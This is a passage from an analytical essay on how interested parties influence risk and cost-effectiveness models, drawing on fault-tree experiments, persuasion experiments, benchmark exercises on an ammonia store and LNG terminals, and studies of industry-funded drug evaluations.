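Defenders of expert elicitation could reply that all this describes poor practice, and that good protocols ask experts about structure as well as numbers. Some protocols do ask about structure. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) argues that engineers designing a new system need experts to help define the structure of the problem, more than has been usual in probabilistic risk assessment. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) describes interviews and workshops as especially useful for identifying risks early, but warns that the results depend heavily on who takes part and how well the facilitator works.

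Montibeller describes a two-day workshop for the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. International experts had to rank categories of low-moisture food, such as cereals and nuts, so that a food hygiene committee could decide which to examine more closely. The model started with two criteria, international trade and the burden of disease. The experts built a shared map of causes and, in discussion, added two criteria covering vulnerabilities in how people produce and consume the food. They changed the model's structure before anyone calculated a ranking, and the committee that had requested the work wanted to know where the hazards were.

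Experts can also decline to answer a question as asked. If an analyst asks how likely the scrubber is to fail when the valve has failed, a good engineer may answer that it depends on why the valve failed. That answer could lead the group to the shared power supply, but it is less likely to lead them to the flood, because the question covers only accidents started by a pump, a pipe or a maintenance crew.

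Experts have the best chance of changing the model early on. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe a protocol from a study of nuclear plant risks in which experts discussed an issue, studied it separately, and met again to compare their approaches before giving any probabilities. The experts had time to object to the framing and did not have to reach a consensus. A talk published by i2Insights (2026) outlines a sequence in which the analyst drafts the questions before the experts agree on what they mean, which makes it easier to correct a question's wording than to notice that one is missing. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) describes a groundwater study in which experts judged the plausibility of five rival models. Even when facilitators ask about whole models in this way, the experts may receive the list of models in advance. If one of nine experts adds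 a fifth branch to the tree after a panel has started, the analyst cannot simply average that expert's answers with the others' answers about four branches, and has to repeat the exercise or set the objection aside.

Timing does not help if the only people who know about a hazard would lose by mentioning it. *Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2023) analyses this problem with the example of an investor and a broker. The investor must choose one of three assets and does not realise that exchange rates matter. Without this knowledge, the investor's best choice is worth 3 to the investor and 2 to the broker. If the broker explains exchange rates, the investor can choose a different asset depending on the rate, which raises the investor's payoff to 5 and cuts the broker's to 1. The broker therefore says nothing, and the investor cannot prove that anything is missing, because a well-informed expert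 can always pass for a less informed one.

The investor can avoid this problem by promising to keep the original choice unless the broker agrees to replace it. The broker can then safely explain exchange rates. The best plan that leaves the broker no worse off gives the investor 4 and the broker 3. Piermont proves that, without a commitment of this kind, no scheme based on voluntary disclosure can guarantee that the expert reveals everything.

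A regulator could hardly promise a plant's owner that mentioning the flood would never make a licence harder to get. But a regulator can consult other experts, whereas Piermont's model has only one. *Path dependence in Operational Research* (Hämäläinen and Lahtinen, 2016) lists the choice of the team among the early steps that can influence a model's results. A hydrologist with no connection to the company has nothing to lose by mentioning the river, but somebody has to invite one before the analyst writes the questions.

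## Experiments on what people miss in an incomplete model

A missing hazard would do less harm if readers of a risk model allowed for it. A regulator could notice that every accident in the chemical plant's model starts with the plant's own equipment or staff, and conclude that the real risk is higher than the model's total. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people do this, mostly by showing them diagrams with parts removed. More recently, economists have run experiments in which they pay one participant to get another to accept a particular reading of the same data.

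### The car that would not start

In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested college students and experienced garage mechanics with a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six branches that each named a type of cause, such as an insufficient battery charge or a defective fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other participants did the same with a tree that lacked three of the named branches. Those causes came under "all other problems", so anyone who noticed the gap should have counted those cases there.

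The students moved few of them.

| Branches missing from the students' tree | Cases in 100 assigned to "all other problems" | Cases that belonged there, judging by the full-tree group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 22.7 | 61.1 |

Students assigned most of the cases from the missing branches to the branches that remained. Those who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26 cases in 100, while those whose tree lacked the branches for the starting system, ignition and vandalism blamed it for 43.

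The mechanics had about fifteen years of experience on average and knew about causes such as ignition faults. They did better than the students but still made only about half of the necessary correction. Mechanics given a pruned tree put about 22 cases in 100 under "all other problems", while those whose tree listed the same causes separately gave them about 44 in total.

These comparisons show that the layout of the tree affected people's estimates, but they do not show which estimates were closer to the truth. Listing vandalism may have made people think it more common than it is. Participants also divided a fixed total of 100 failures, whereas leaving a hazard out of a risk model lowers the total as well. When the omitted risk is large, even a generous allowance for "other" causes does little to correct that total. If a regulator guessed that half of the chemical plant's releases come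 from causes outside the model, this would only double the company's estimate, but the flood makes the true figure 78 times higher.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. But splitting one branch into two made people think it more important, even though the two halves covered the same causes. An interested party could exploit this without leaving anything out. A carmaker facing complaints could list "owner left the lights on" and "owner ignored the battery warning" as separate branches, and group all its design faults under one.

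When the probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, a long list of causes can also raise their total. Suppose people are reluctant to give any listed cause a probability below 1%. A list of 100 independent causes then implies at least a 63% chance that one or more will occur, even if most are fanciful. This would help objectors, who may find it easier to add causes than to defend a high probability for any one of them.

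### Why "all other problems" gets too little

People may have had a good reason to give "all other problems" so few cases. If a competent engineer drew the tree, it is sensible to assume that anything left out is rare. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, which they called credibility, by varying how believable the tree's cover story was. They compared it with two others. One was availability, meaning that people may not think of the ignition if the tree doesn't mention it. The other was ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to. A corroded cable, for example, could count as a battery problem or a starting problem, so people may assign it to whichever branch is still there. To separate availability from ambiguity, Russo and Kolzow observed how people came up with causes and, separately, how they sorted causes into categories.

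They found that availability broadly threatened the accuracy of such estimates, and that ambiguity reduced it further whenever the tree's designer could not remove it. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the shortfall. If people were trusting whoever drew the tree, telling them that the designer was an interested party might be enough to make them allow more for "other". If they have not thought of the missing causes, the same warning could make them suspicious without giving them any idea of what to add.

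Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, found a remedy that fits this explanation. The shortfall shrank when the managers they tested generated more causes. This remedy can help only readers who know enough to think of the missing hazard. A regulator listing more ways a chemical plant could release gas may well think of the river, but is unlikely to think of a defect peculiar to one make of valve.

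Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that availability and ambiguity cannot fully explain the results. They added a tendency to start from an even split, which Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call the equalising bias. An even split gives "all other problems" a starting value of 14 cases in 100 when the tree has seven branches and 25 when it has four, well short of the 47 that belonged there in the students' first pruned tree. The bias also helps to explain why splitting a branch makes it seem more important. Fox and Clemen found that people who knew more about a subject showed less of the bias, but that even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible.

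An equal starting share can't fully explain the students' estimates either. They gave "all other problems" 14 cases when an equal share would have been 25, perhaps because they expected a branch with that name to be small. People's guesses for "other" are likely to be too low, so it is safer to base its probability on the historical record, as Kaplan and Garrick proposed.

In the car experiment, the researchers chose which branches to remove and had nothing to gain from making batteries look unreliable. The results suggest that an interested party could often leave something out without people noticing. The experiment did not test whether having a stake makes people propose a model that suits their interests. Testing that would require an experiment in which some participants have a stake and others do not.

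### Advisers with something to gain

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, ran such an experiment to test Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory. They recruited participants online and paired advisers with investors. Both saw whether an imaginary company had succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. Both also knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, between the second year and the ninth, and that its chance of success was constant before the change and constant after it. The investor had to estimate the chance of success under the current chief executive. The adviser, who was free to lie, first sent the investor a message giving the date of the change, the success rate before it and the success rate after it.

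A third of the advisers did best if the investor's estimate was high, a third if it was low, and a third if it was accurate. Investors knew about these incentives but didn't know which one their adviser had. Because Barron and Fries assigned the incentives at random, they could attribute systematic differences between the messages to them. The incentive was small, a chance to win a £3.75 bonus.

In one version of the experiment, 180 advisers knew the true date and success rates. In another, 180 different advisers knew only what the investors knew, and the investors were aware of this. The table gives the average effect of each incentive in percentage points, compared with advisers who did best if the investor was accurate.

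| Adviser | Claimed current success rate | Claimed earlier success rate | Investor's estimate of the current rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, wants a high estimate | +12.0 | −3.0 | +5.1 |
| Informed, wants a low estimate | −9.8 | +2.5 | −6.4 |
| Uninformed, wants a high estimate | +12.5 | −5.4 | +4.0 |
| Uninformed, wants a low estimate | −7.0 | +7.3 | −5.6 |

Advisers with a stake moved the current success rate in the direction that paid them and the earlier rate in the opposite direction. Barron and Fries illustrate why with a company that changed its chief executive after year six and has a current success rate of 50%. An adviser who wants a high estimate can claim that the change came after year three, which places more of the good years under the current chief executive, and put the current rate at 72%. This leaves fewer successes in the earlier period, so the adviser also lowers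 the earlier rate from 66% to 33% to stay consistent with the record.

Investors moved towards the adviser's target even when they knew that the adviser had no extra information. Standard economic theories of persuasion do not predict this, because in them an adviser with nothing to reveal has no influence. Barron and Fries did not design their two versions for direct comparison. *Experiment on Narratives and Information in Persuasion* (2026), an ongoing study at the University of California, San Diego, examines how private information and narrative persuasion interact in a single setting.

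In further rounds, each investor chose between a human adviser's message and a computer's, without knowing which was which. In the first rounds, the computer always sent the true model, and investors still chose the human's message 49% of the time. In later rounds, the computer always gave the correct current rate, but the date and earlier rate it gave sometimes fitted the record well and sometimes poorly. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's message when these details fitted well, although the details had no bearing on what investors were trying to predict.

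Competition also restrained the human advisers, who saw the computer's message before writing their own. When the computer's message fitted the record well, advisers with a stake sent less exaggerated messages that fitted the record better. This is more encouraging than Schwartzstein and Sunderam's result that competing persuaders can leave a receiver no wiser. But one of the two competitors here was always trying to help, and a regulator facing a company and its opponents cannot assume that either of them is.

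The experiment gives little support to the idea that structure matters more than numbers. Informed advisers with a stake shifted the current rate, the number the investor cared about, about four times as far as the earlier rate. Barron and Fries also compared investors who saw the whole message with investors who saw only the claimed current rate. On average, the explanation made no difference to how closely investors followed the claim. The worst-fitting explanations left investors about three percentage points further from the claim than no explanation did, and the best-fitting ones brought them less than one point closer.

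Advisers also seem to have influenced which evidence investors used. Investors gave more weight to successes and failures from the years when, according to the adviser, the current chief executive was in charge. An investor could therefore reject the adviser's 72% and still accept the claim about which years counted, much as a regulator could dispute a plant's failure rate without questioning the period used to calculate it.

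Advisers who knew the true success rates rarely claimed rates that exactly matched the record, while uninformed advisers did so much more often. Some informed advisers may have worried that an exact match would look too convincing. Barron and Fries suggest that it might look suspicious from someone who knows the true rates, since chance would normally make the record differ from them a little.

Misdating a change of chief executive is still very different from leaving a flood out of a risk model. Every investor saw all ten years and knew there had been exactly one change, so the adviser could not hide a year or a cause. *Causal Narratives*, by Charles and Kendall, comes closer to a choice of structure because it tests causal diagrams with an arrow pointing the wrong way. In its example, social media use and depression are correlated because depression leads people to use social media. A ban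 would then do nothing about depression, but parents who accept a diagram with that arrow reversed may support one. Barron and Fries report that such diagrams influence beliefs, but that the people who passed them on in Charles and Kendall's study had no strategic reason to do so.

According to Ambuehl and colleagues, people find it hard to judge a model's numerical fit to data, but many can tell whether the data contain the correlations that a causal diagram implies. This skill requires data, so it would not help anyone notice that a diagram omits flooding at a plant that has never flooded.

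None of these experiments let a person with a stake draw or prune a risk model. To test whether interested parties shape assessments through a model's structure, a researcher could randomly assign mechanics to act for a carmaker or for a dissatisfied customer, and ask each to draw a fault tree and fill in the probabilities. The researcher could then swap one side's probabilities into the other side's tree, wherever the branches matched, to see how much of the disagreement came from the branches and how much from the probabilities.

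### Disclosure, preparation and warnings

Barron and Fries tested three ways of protecting investors, with 90 investors in each group, and compared them with the version in which advisers knew the truth. In that version, investors whose advisers had a stake in a high or low estimate were wrong by 15.3 percentage points on average. Telling investors what their adviser stood to gain reduced the error by 0.7 points. Asking investors to work out their own interpretation before they saw the adviser's increased the error by 0.5 points. Hiding the company's record from the adviser, who then could not tailor a story to it, reduced the error by 0.1 points. None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

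The second measure's failure is surprising, given that Dubé-Rioux and Russo succeeded with managers, but the tasks were different. Managers who thought of more causes were filling a gap in the tree, whereas the investors already had all the data and were trying to make sense of a random sequence of successes and failures. The investors' own interpretations could easily be wrong, and might fit the record less well than the adviser's.

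Disclosure greatly narrowed the gap between the estimates of investors whose advisers wanted high answers and those whose advisers wanted low ones. But about 30% of the messages from advisers with a stake were true, and investors could not tell which. With disclosure, investors' error fell by about 1.6 points when the adviser had lied and rose by about 2.4 points when the adviser had told the truth. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, but the rise on its own was not. A regulator who discounts everything a company submits could have the same problem and reject accurate models along with ones slanted in the company's favor.

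Warning people that somebody may be misleading them is a stronger measure than disclosing that person's incentive. Barron and Fries (2025), in *Narrative Persuasion 3*, registered a plan to test such warnings with 720 new participants. One group of investors would read that advisers with a conflict of interest may bias their messages, and would then see a reminder on the decision screen whenever their own adviser had such a conflict. Another group would see only the adviser's incentives. The plan puts the effect of persuasion without any protection at 4.8 percentage points, and the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 2.7 points. It would probably not detect the effect of a warning that removed a quarter of the advisers' influence, which is 1.2 points.

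## When several teams assess the same plant

Comparing several risk assessments of the same plant is the closest thing to an experiment on interested parties outside the laboratory. The plant is the same for every team, so differences between the results come from the teams and their instructions. If no team has anything to gain, the spread in results shows how far honest choices alone can move an estimate. If the teams work for opposing parties, their results may also favour whoever hired them.

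### Seven teams and one ammonia store

From 1998 to 2001 the European Union funded a comparison called ASSURANCE. Lauridsen and colleagues gave seven teams the same documents about a real ammonia store and arranged a visit to the site. The teams came from research institutes, a university, a consultancy and the British safety regulator. None had an evident stake in the comparison, since the plant's owners stayed anonymous and no licence depended on the outcome.

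Each of the seven teams began by listing hazards in its own way. The lists differed a good deal in detail, but all included the most important accidents. The teams then assessed the same eleven accidents: broken pipes, burst tanks and failures of the arms used to unload ammonia from ships and trucks. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen. After comparing the results, the organisers set some of the assumptions and asked the teams to recalculate. The table covers five of the eleven accidents.

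| Accident | Lowest estimate (per year) | Highest estimate (per year) | Highest ÷ lowest | Same ratio after recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 4.1 in a million | 5.8 in a thousand | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1.5 in ten million | 3.7 in a thousand | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 2 in 100 million | 4 in ten thousand | 20,000 | 6 |
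| Main feed pipe leaks badly | 5 in a million | 2.1 in ten thousand | 42 | 26 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 1.5 in a billion | 2.3 in ten million | 150 | 3,100 |

Every team worked from the same list of accidents, so missing accidents cannot explain this spread. Differences in the teams' written assumptions explain much of it. For the main feed pipe, teams 1 and 4 used nearly the same failure rate per metre, but team 1 assessed 966 metres of pipe and team 4 only 50, so team 1's estimate was 19 times team 4's. Team 7 assessed 1,000 metres but used a lower failure rate, so its estimate was about a fifth of team 1's. Team 3 assessed only ten metres but had the highest estimate, 210 leaks in a million years. At the team's own rate for mechanical failure, ten metres of pipe would fail about once in a million years. Nearly all the rest came from external impacts, which team 3 modelled separately and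 team 1 included in its general failure rate.

Estimates for the ship's unloading arm differed in a similar way. Team 7 took one failure in 100,000 years as its overall figure. Team 3 used the same figure for mechanical failure alone, then added excess pressure and other causes, such as the arm moving too far, and its total was 580 times higher. Team 4's estimate was almost as high, at 5 failures in 1,000 years, but it used a single overall frequency without separating causes, so choosing a high frequency raised the estimate about as much as adding causes did. The lowest estimate in the table, team 5's 4.1 failures in a million years, may be a mistake. The team assumed six cargoes a year and 6.8 failures per million cargoes, which gives 41 failures in a million years.

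Team 3 divided failures of the truck's arm into four causes: a mechanical break, the truck moving by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected one. Published data covered only the mechanical break, so the analysts guessed the other three frequencies, and their guesses dominated the estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues consider the result exceptionally pessimistic. Without it, the teams' recalculated estimates would differ 40-fold instead of 14,000-fold. It is hard to say whether structure or numbers caused this gap, because the team's model required three extra frequencies, which raised the estimate so much only because the team guessed high.

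The organisers blamed part of the original spread on the exercise itself, because the teams had little contact with the plant's staff and the accident descriptions did not specify how much pipe to include. For the recalculation, all the teams assumed ten metres of each pipe, eight ship deliveries a year and ten truck deliveries. For most of the eleven accidents, the highest estimate was then no more than about 50 times the lowest. The teams came close to agreeing about the ten-inch pipe, which one team had previously assumed was in use for only twenty hours a year. They still disagreed about the unloading arms because they were counting different causes. Even when teams 1 and 2 used the same hourly failure rate for the truck's arm and the same number of deliveries, their estimates differed 16-fold, because team 1 allowed eight hours for each delivery and team 2 less than one.

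### What the exercise could measure

The organisers could not measure how much of the spread came from the structure of the models. They would have had to run every model on the same inputs, and the models contained different events. A model without flanges, for example, cannot use the probability that a flange is badly connected. Lauridsen and colleagues could therefore quantify only the differences in parameters. They could not separate uncertainty about a model's form from uncertainty about its completeness, and they concluded that the distinction was mainly of academic interest. Comparisons like this one may make parameters look more important than structure because differences in parameters are easier to measure.

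When the organisers rated the sources of uncertainty by judgment instead, they rated the definition of the accident highest and differences between the teams' hazard lists among the lowest. For example, some teams took the bursting of the large refrigerated tank to mean that the tank vanished and released all its ammonia at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one assumed that the roof partially collapsed. The teams' estimates of the distance at which the gas could still kill one person in a hundred ranged from 250 metres to almost 5 kilometres.

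Other gaps between the teams' results came from a lack of knowledge. If a ship's tank broke, estimates of the same distance ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. The teams' assumptions about how much of the spilled ammonia would evaporate from the water ranged from 8% to 60%, and nobody knew the right figure.

The six teams that estimated frequencies agreed much better on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All six put the bursting of a truck's tank among the least likely, and four put the failure of the ship's arm among the most likely. This agreement is somewhat reassuring for an engineer deciding what to repair first. But the seventh team, which did not use probabilities, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It counted how many independent barriers would have to fail together before an accident could happen. The truck's tank had only one or two, so its bursting ranked among the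 most likely accidents, while the ship's arm had four, so its failure ranked among the least likely. This method ignores how reliable each barrier is. The first six teams' agreement may therefore be partly due to their shared approach, since a change of approach altered the ranking more than large differences in the estimated frequencies did.

A planner who has to decide where people may live needs to know the level of risk as well as the ranking. Under a Dutch rule for existing plants, the risk of death to someone who stays in one place all year must not exceed one in 100,000. One team put the boundary of the area above this limit an average of 125 metres from the plant, while another put it at 1,310 metres. The teams were also fairly consistent in whether they estimated high or low. Team 3 had the highest original estimate for nine of the eleven accidents. A company that knew this could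 have lowered its estimated risk by hiring a different team, without asking anyone to leave out a cause or change a number.

### Other teams without a stake

Before ASSURANCE, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had organised a similar exercise with eleven teams from 1988 to 1990, and their results also differed widely. Lauridsen and colleagues mention a still earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's own error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. A regulator who had read only one of those assessments would have badly underestimated how much the estimate depended on which team had made it.

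Analysts had even more freedom with hydrogen, because they had less experience with it. In *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, Ham, Marangon and colleagues asked nine organisations to assess an imaginary hydrogen filling station using their usual methods. The results were so different in kind that the organisers could hardly compare them, and they added a second stage in which everyone analysed the same few accidents.

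Two teams in the first stage sorted accidents into a grid of severity and likelihood. One put more than twenty accidents in the red zone, even after allowing for alarms and emergency shutdown. The other put all of its accidents in the green zone, where the station needs no further precautions. The results differed partly because the teams drew the boundaries between their categories in different places, so the same accident could be red on one grid and green on the other. The organisations' estimates of the probability that escaping hydrogen would not catch fire also differed, ranging from zero to 85%.

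### Three assessments of a gas terminal at Oxnard

Clients with different interests commissioned risk assessments of a liquefied natural gas terminal proposed for Oxnard, California. Western LNG Terminal, a company owned by gas utilities, applied in 1974 to import the gas at three places on the California coast, including Oxnard. Natural gas cooled to a liquid takes up about a six-hundredth of its original volume. If the liquid spills from a ship or tank, it boils off into a cloud that may drift for kilometres before it ignites. *The Role of Risk Assessment in a Political Decision Process* (Lathrop and Linnerooth, 1981) compared three assessments of this danger.

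Western hired the consulting firm Science Applications, which modelled ship collisions, tank ruptures, the drift of the cloud and the resulting deaths. The firm called the risk "extremely low". It calculated a yearly probability of one in 710 septendecillion, a number with 57 digits, for the worst accident it considered, which would kill 113,000 people. Multiplying enough small probabilities can produce such a figure, but the real probability can hardly be that low, because almost any cause missing from the model, such as sabotage, would be more likely.

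The staff of the Federal Power Commission, which had to approve the project, used simpler models and fewer resources. They assumed that only ship accidents mattered, and that these would happen no closer to land than the end of the terminal's long pier. They calculated that nobody on shore would die, because neither the cloud nor the heat of a fire would travel 6,000 feet. They called the risk "negligible" and gave no figure.

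Yet the same staff put the probability of a ship collision more than 5,600 times higher than Western's consultants did. This gap was purely numerical, and it is far larger than most of the disagreements in ASSURANCE. It made no difference to the staff's conclusion, because their assumption about where ships would collide meant that no accident could reach the shore, however often collisions happened. But the staff had no commercial stake in the terminal. Lathrop and Linnerooth also consider it technically plausible that only ship accidents mattered, although the staff offered no analysis to support this.

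The city of Oxnard hired a third group, Socio-Economic Systems, which described 26 scenarios, each with a map of the area that a gas cloud or fire might cover for a given spill and wind direction. Up to 70,000 people lived inside the mapped areas. The firm gave no probabilities for the scenarios, although the worst ones must have been very unlikely.

In a separate calculation, the city's consultants combined the most pessimistic assumptions and numbers from the other two assessments and a Coast Guard study. This produced 5.74 expected deaths a year, 380 times as many as Western's consultants had estimated. No other expert had proposed that combination, but the city's consultants did not have to invent any extreme values, because differences between inputs multiply. For example, if an estimate is the product of three inputs, making each one a little over seven times higher makes the result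 380 times higher.

The maps seem to have influenced the public debate more than the calculation did. Kunreuther, Linnerooth and colleagues (1983) report in *Risk Analysis and Decision Processes* that the maps gave opponents of the terminal the argument they needed, and that the city council began to waver. The council had originally favoured the terminal, so it may not have wanted a high estimate from its consultants. The city stood to gain tax revenue from the project and to suffer most from an accident.

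### How the question of need disappeared

By the summer of 1977, Western expected not to get all the approvals it needed for any of its three sites. Together with the utilities, other businesses and trade unions, it pressed the state legislature for a new procedure. Until then, the authorities had asked both whether California needed the gas and where a terminal should go. The legislature took the need for granted when it passed a siting law in September 1977. The law gave a single state commission the power to license a terminal and allowed only remote sites on land.

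From then on, official assessments compared sites only with one another, not with the option of building nothing. Another commission looked at 82 sites and found four that met the conditions. The argument then narrowed to whether earthquake faults made one of them, Point Conception, unsafe. While experts studied the faults, California's need for imported gas shrank, so the utilities eventually shelved the terminal.

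The documents show that Western campaigned openly for a procedure that suited it, which leaves little doubt about its motive. But Western did not dictate the law. The utilities wanted to build near a city, and the requirement for a remote site ruled out Oxnard, where their own consultants had found hardly any risk. A remote terminal would also cost more, although Kunreuther and colleagues point out that regulated utilities could earn a fixed percentage on their capital costs and pass the expense on to consumers. Most importantly, the companies had changed the scope of a public decision. This is related to leaving a pathway out of a risk model, but it happens in a legislature, where opponents can see it and vote against it.

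### Gas terminals in four countries

Oxnard was part of a larger study by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute near Vienna. The study also covered terminals in Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. *Liquefied Energy Gas Terminal Risk* (Mandl and Lathrop, 1983) compared the technical assessments, three of which were for Point Conception. These were by Science Applications, the consultants Arthur D. Little and the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which had replaced the Federal Power Commission. The table ranks the three assessments by how far each choice raised the estimate.

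| Choice | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of events included | Science Applications | Arthur D. Little | Federal staff |
| Probability of a spill after a ship collision | Federal staff | Arthur D. Little | Science Applications |
| Size of spills from ships | Arthur D. Little | Science Applications | Federal staff |
| Distance a gas cloud travels over water | Arthur D. Little | Federal staff | Science Applications |
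| Overall risk | Federal staff | Arthur D. Little | Science Applications |

Science Applications, the firm Western had hired, included the widest range of events and still arrived at the lowest overall risk, while the federal staff included the fewest events and arrived at the highest. This is the opposite of what one would expect if interested parties influenced assessments mainly by leaving events out. If the firm was trying to please its client, it did so through its numbers. Its yearly probability of a spill from a ship accident was about 10,000 times lower than the federal staff's.

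It can be difficult to tell whether an assumption makes an assessment more or less cautious. Science Applications assumed that each person under a drifting gas cloud had a 10% chance of igniting it. The federal staff assumed a 1% chance for each house. At Point Conception, where very few people lived nearby, the higher figure raised the estimated risk, because with the lower one the cloud might never catch fire. Near a town, the lower figure could be the more pessimistic choice, since the cloud could spread over many more people before somebody ignited it. An earlier version of the comparison, in Mandl and Lathrop's *Assessment and Comparison of Liquefied Energy Gas Terminal Risk* (1981), concluded that each assessment was more cautious than the rest on some points and less cautious on others.

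In Scotland, residents near a planned terminal at Braefoot Bay wrote their own assessment, which concentrated on ships and the jetty and left out the storage tanks. Even without the tanks, they put a neighbour's yearly risk of death at about one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit they considered fair. According to Mandl and Lathrop, they took their accident probabilities from the British safety regulator rather than producing their own.

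The Scottish local authorities hoped the terminal would bring jobs, and their consultants found no reason to doubt that the companies could run it safely. The consultants described probabilities in words such as "low" and did not estimate deaths. The omission may reflect a lack of detailed plans, which British procedure did not require the companies to supply at that stage. The residents finished their assessment after the public inquiry had closed, and the authorities never gave it an open hearing.

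Interests explain the German case less well. The federal shipping authority commissioned an expert, who reported that there was no danger. The authority did not believe him and continued to consider the risk significant.

Some gaps appeared in all the assessments that Mandl and Lathrop reviewed, whoever paid for them, and convention explains these gaps better than the sponsors' interests do. None of the assessments included sabotage, perhaps because nobody knew how to estimate its frequency. All of them considered only accidents at the terminals, so they left out people who might die in a severe winter if gas ran short. In California this omission worked against the applicant, which had justified the project by the danger of a shortage.

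### What the differences say about interests

Mandl and Lathrop think clients' expectations and analysts' scientific backgrounds probably explain some of the differences between the assessments, but they say they cannot prove it. The most partisan results do lean in the expected direction. Western's consultants found very little risk, and the Scottish residents found a great deal.

The size of the gaps cannot show that interests caused them, because the ASSURANCE teams had no stake in the results and still disagreed by factors of thousands about single failures. Only estimates that consistently favored the teams' clients could show it, and a handful of gas terminals is too few to establish such a pattern. Even if clients' interests had no influence, Western's consultants would have had a one-in-three chance of producing the lowest of the three totals for Point Conception. At Oxnard, the federal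 staff, rather than a company's consultants, found no risk large enough to quantify.

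## Statistical studies of models made or paid for by interested parties

Medicine and banking, unlike gas terminals, have enough models for researchers to check whether the results consistently favour whoever made or paid for them. Drug companies model whether their products are worth the price, and banks estimate the risk of their own loans.

A cost-effectiveness model of a medicine estimates benefits as well as harms, but it has a structure and parameters just as a risk model does. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one QALY and a year in poor health as less. The model compares the new drug with another treatment, called the comparator, and produces a ratio:

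cost per QALY = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs

Health services and insurers use this figure to decide whether to pay for a drug and to negotiate its price, so the manufacturer wants it to be low.

A hypothetical cancer drug costs $60,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds 0.3 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) during a three-year trial, or $200,000 per QALY. If the company's analysts model thirty years instead and assume that survivors go on benefiting, they might add another 0.5 QALYs, which lowers the figure to $75,000. To get the same figure over three years, they would have to claim that the drug costs only $22,500 more, and the health service would know this was false because it knows the price. The longer horizon may well be right, since a drug that cures people does benefit them after the trial ends, but nobody has yet observed those later years.

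### Published studies of medicines

The largest study, *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022), examined 8,192 published analyses, of which industry had wholly or partly funded 2,437. Among the 5,877 analyses that found the new treatment both more effective and more expensive, the cost per QALY was 33% lower in the industry-funded ones (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). A gap of that size would reduce a cost of $75,000 per QALY to about $50,000, a common limit for what health services will pay. Across all 8,192 analyses, the industry-funded ones had about twice the odds of a result below $50,000.

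These figures are adjusted for disease, region, year, type of treatment and quality of the analysis. They are also adjusted for two choices of scope, namely whether the analysis followed patients for life and whether it counted costs to society as a whole or only to the health system. Neither a simple preference for lifetime models nor the choice of whose costs to count can therefore explain the gap. *Perspective and Costing in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* reached the same conclusion about the choice of costs by comparing medians. Industry-funded studies had a median of $18,000 per QALY and others $31,000 when both counted only healthcare costs, and the medians were $27,000 and $36,000 when both counted costs to society.

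Other structural choices could still be responsible. Two lifetime models can rest on very different assumptions about how long patients survive after the trial, and Xie and Zhou could not judge from the registry they used whether each comparator was fair. They found a significant gap among analyses built on models but not among those that analysed patient data from a single trial. They attribute this to modellers' freedom to choose inputs from many sources. But modellers also have more freedom over structure, and a gap is harder to detect among the trial-based analyses because there were fewer of them.

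*Industry-sponsored economic studies in oncology vs studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations* (2003) reviewed 150 economic studies of cancer care and found that industry-funded studies were 2.56 times as likely to use cost-minimisation analysis, which treats the alternatives as equally effective and compares only their costs. This structure suits a company whose drug is cheaper but no better. However, companies and nonprofit organisations studied different kinds of treatment, which may explain the difference in method.

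In most comparisons of published studies, differences in results may reflect what was studied rather than who paid for it. A company has good reason to pay for an analysis of a drug that it expects to do well, and its drugs may be better value than the treatments other people study. In *Reviewing the quality, health benefit and value for money of chemotherapy* (2017), a review of models for advanced breast cancer, 14 of 25 industry-funded results showed a drug to be worth its cost, compared with 1 of 23 others, but the two groups of studies did not necessarily assess the same drugs.

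Studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, offer a partial check on whether funding affects results, because several companies sell competing versions. According to *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* (2013), every company-funded study favoured the funder's statin, including studies that compared it with a rival's. If two companies each find their own statin better value than the other's for the same patients, at least one is wrong. It is less clear how often the studies contradicted each other in this way.

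Selective publication could also produce a gap without anyone slanting a model, if companies commission honest models and publish only the favourable ones. About 70% of the published results in Xie and Zhou's sample were below $50,000 per QALY and only about 20% were above $100,000. Bell and colleagues had found nearly the same proportions in 2006. Xie and Zhou take this as a sign that unfavourable results go unpublished, although researchers may just prefer to study promising treatments. They add that the true sponsorship bias could be larger than their estimate. If companies publish selectively, however, the bias in the models themselves could be smaller than the estimate.

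### Two assessments of the same drug

A company that wants a health service to pay for its drug often has to submit a model, whether or not the result is favourable, and independent analysts assess the same drug. Comparing the two assessments rules out the possibility that company models give more favourable results because companies fund better products, and it avoids most of the problem of selective publication.

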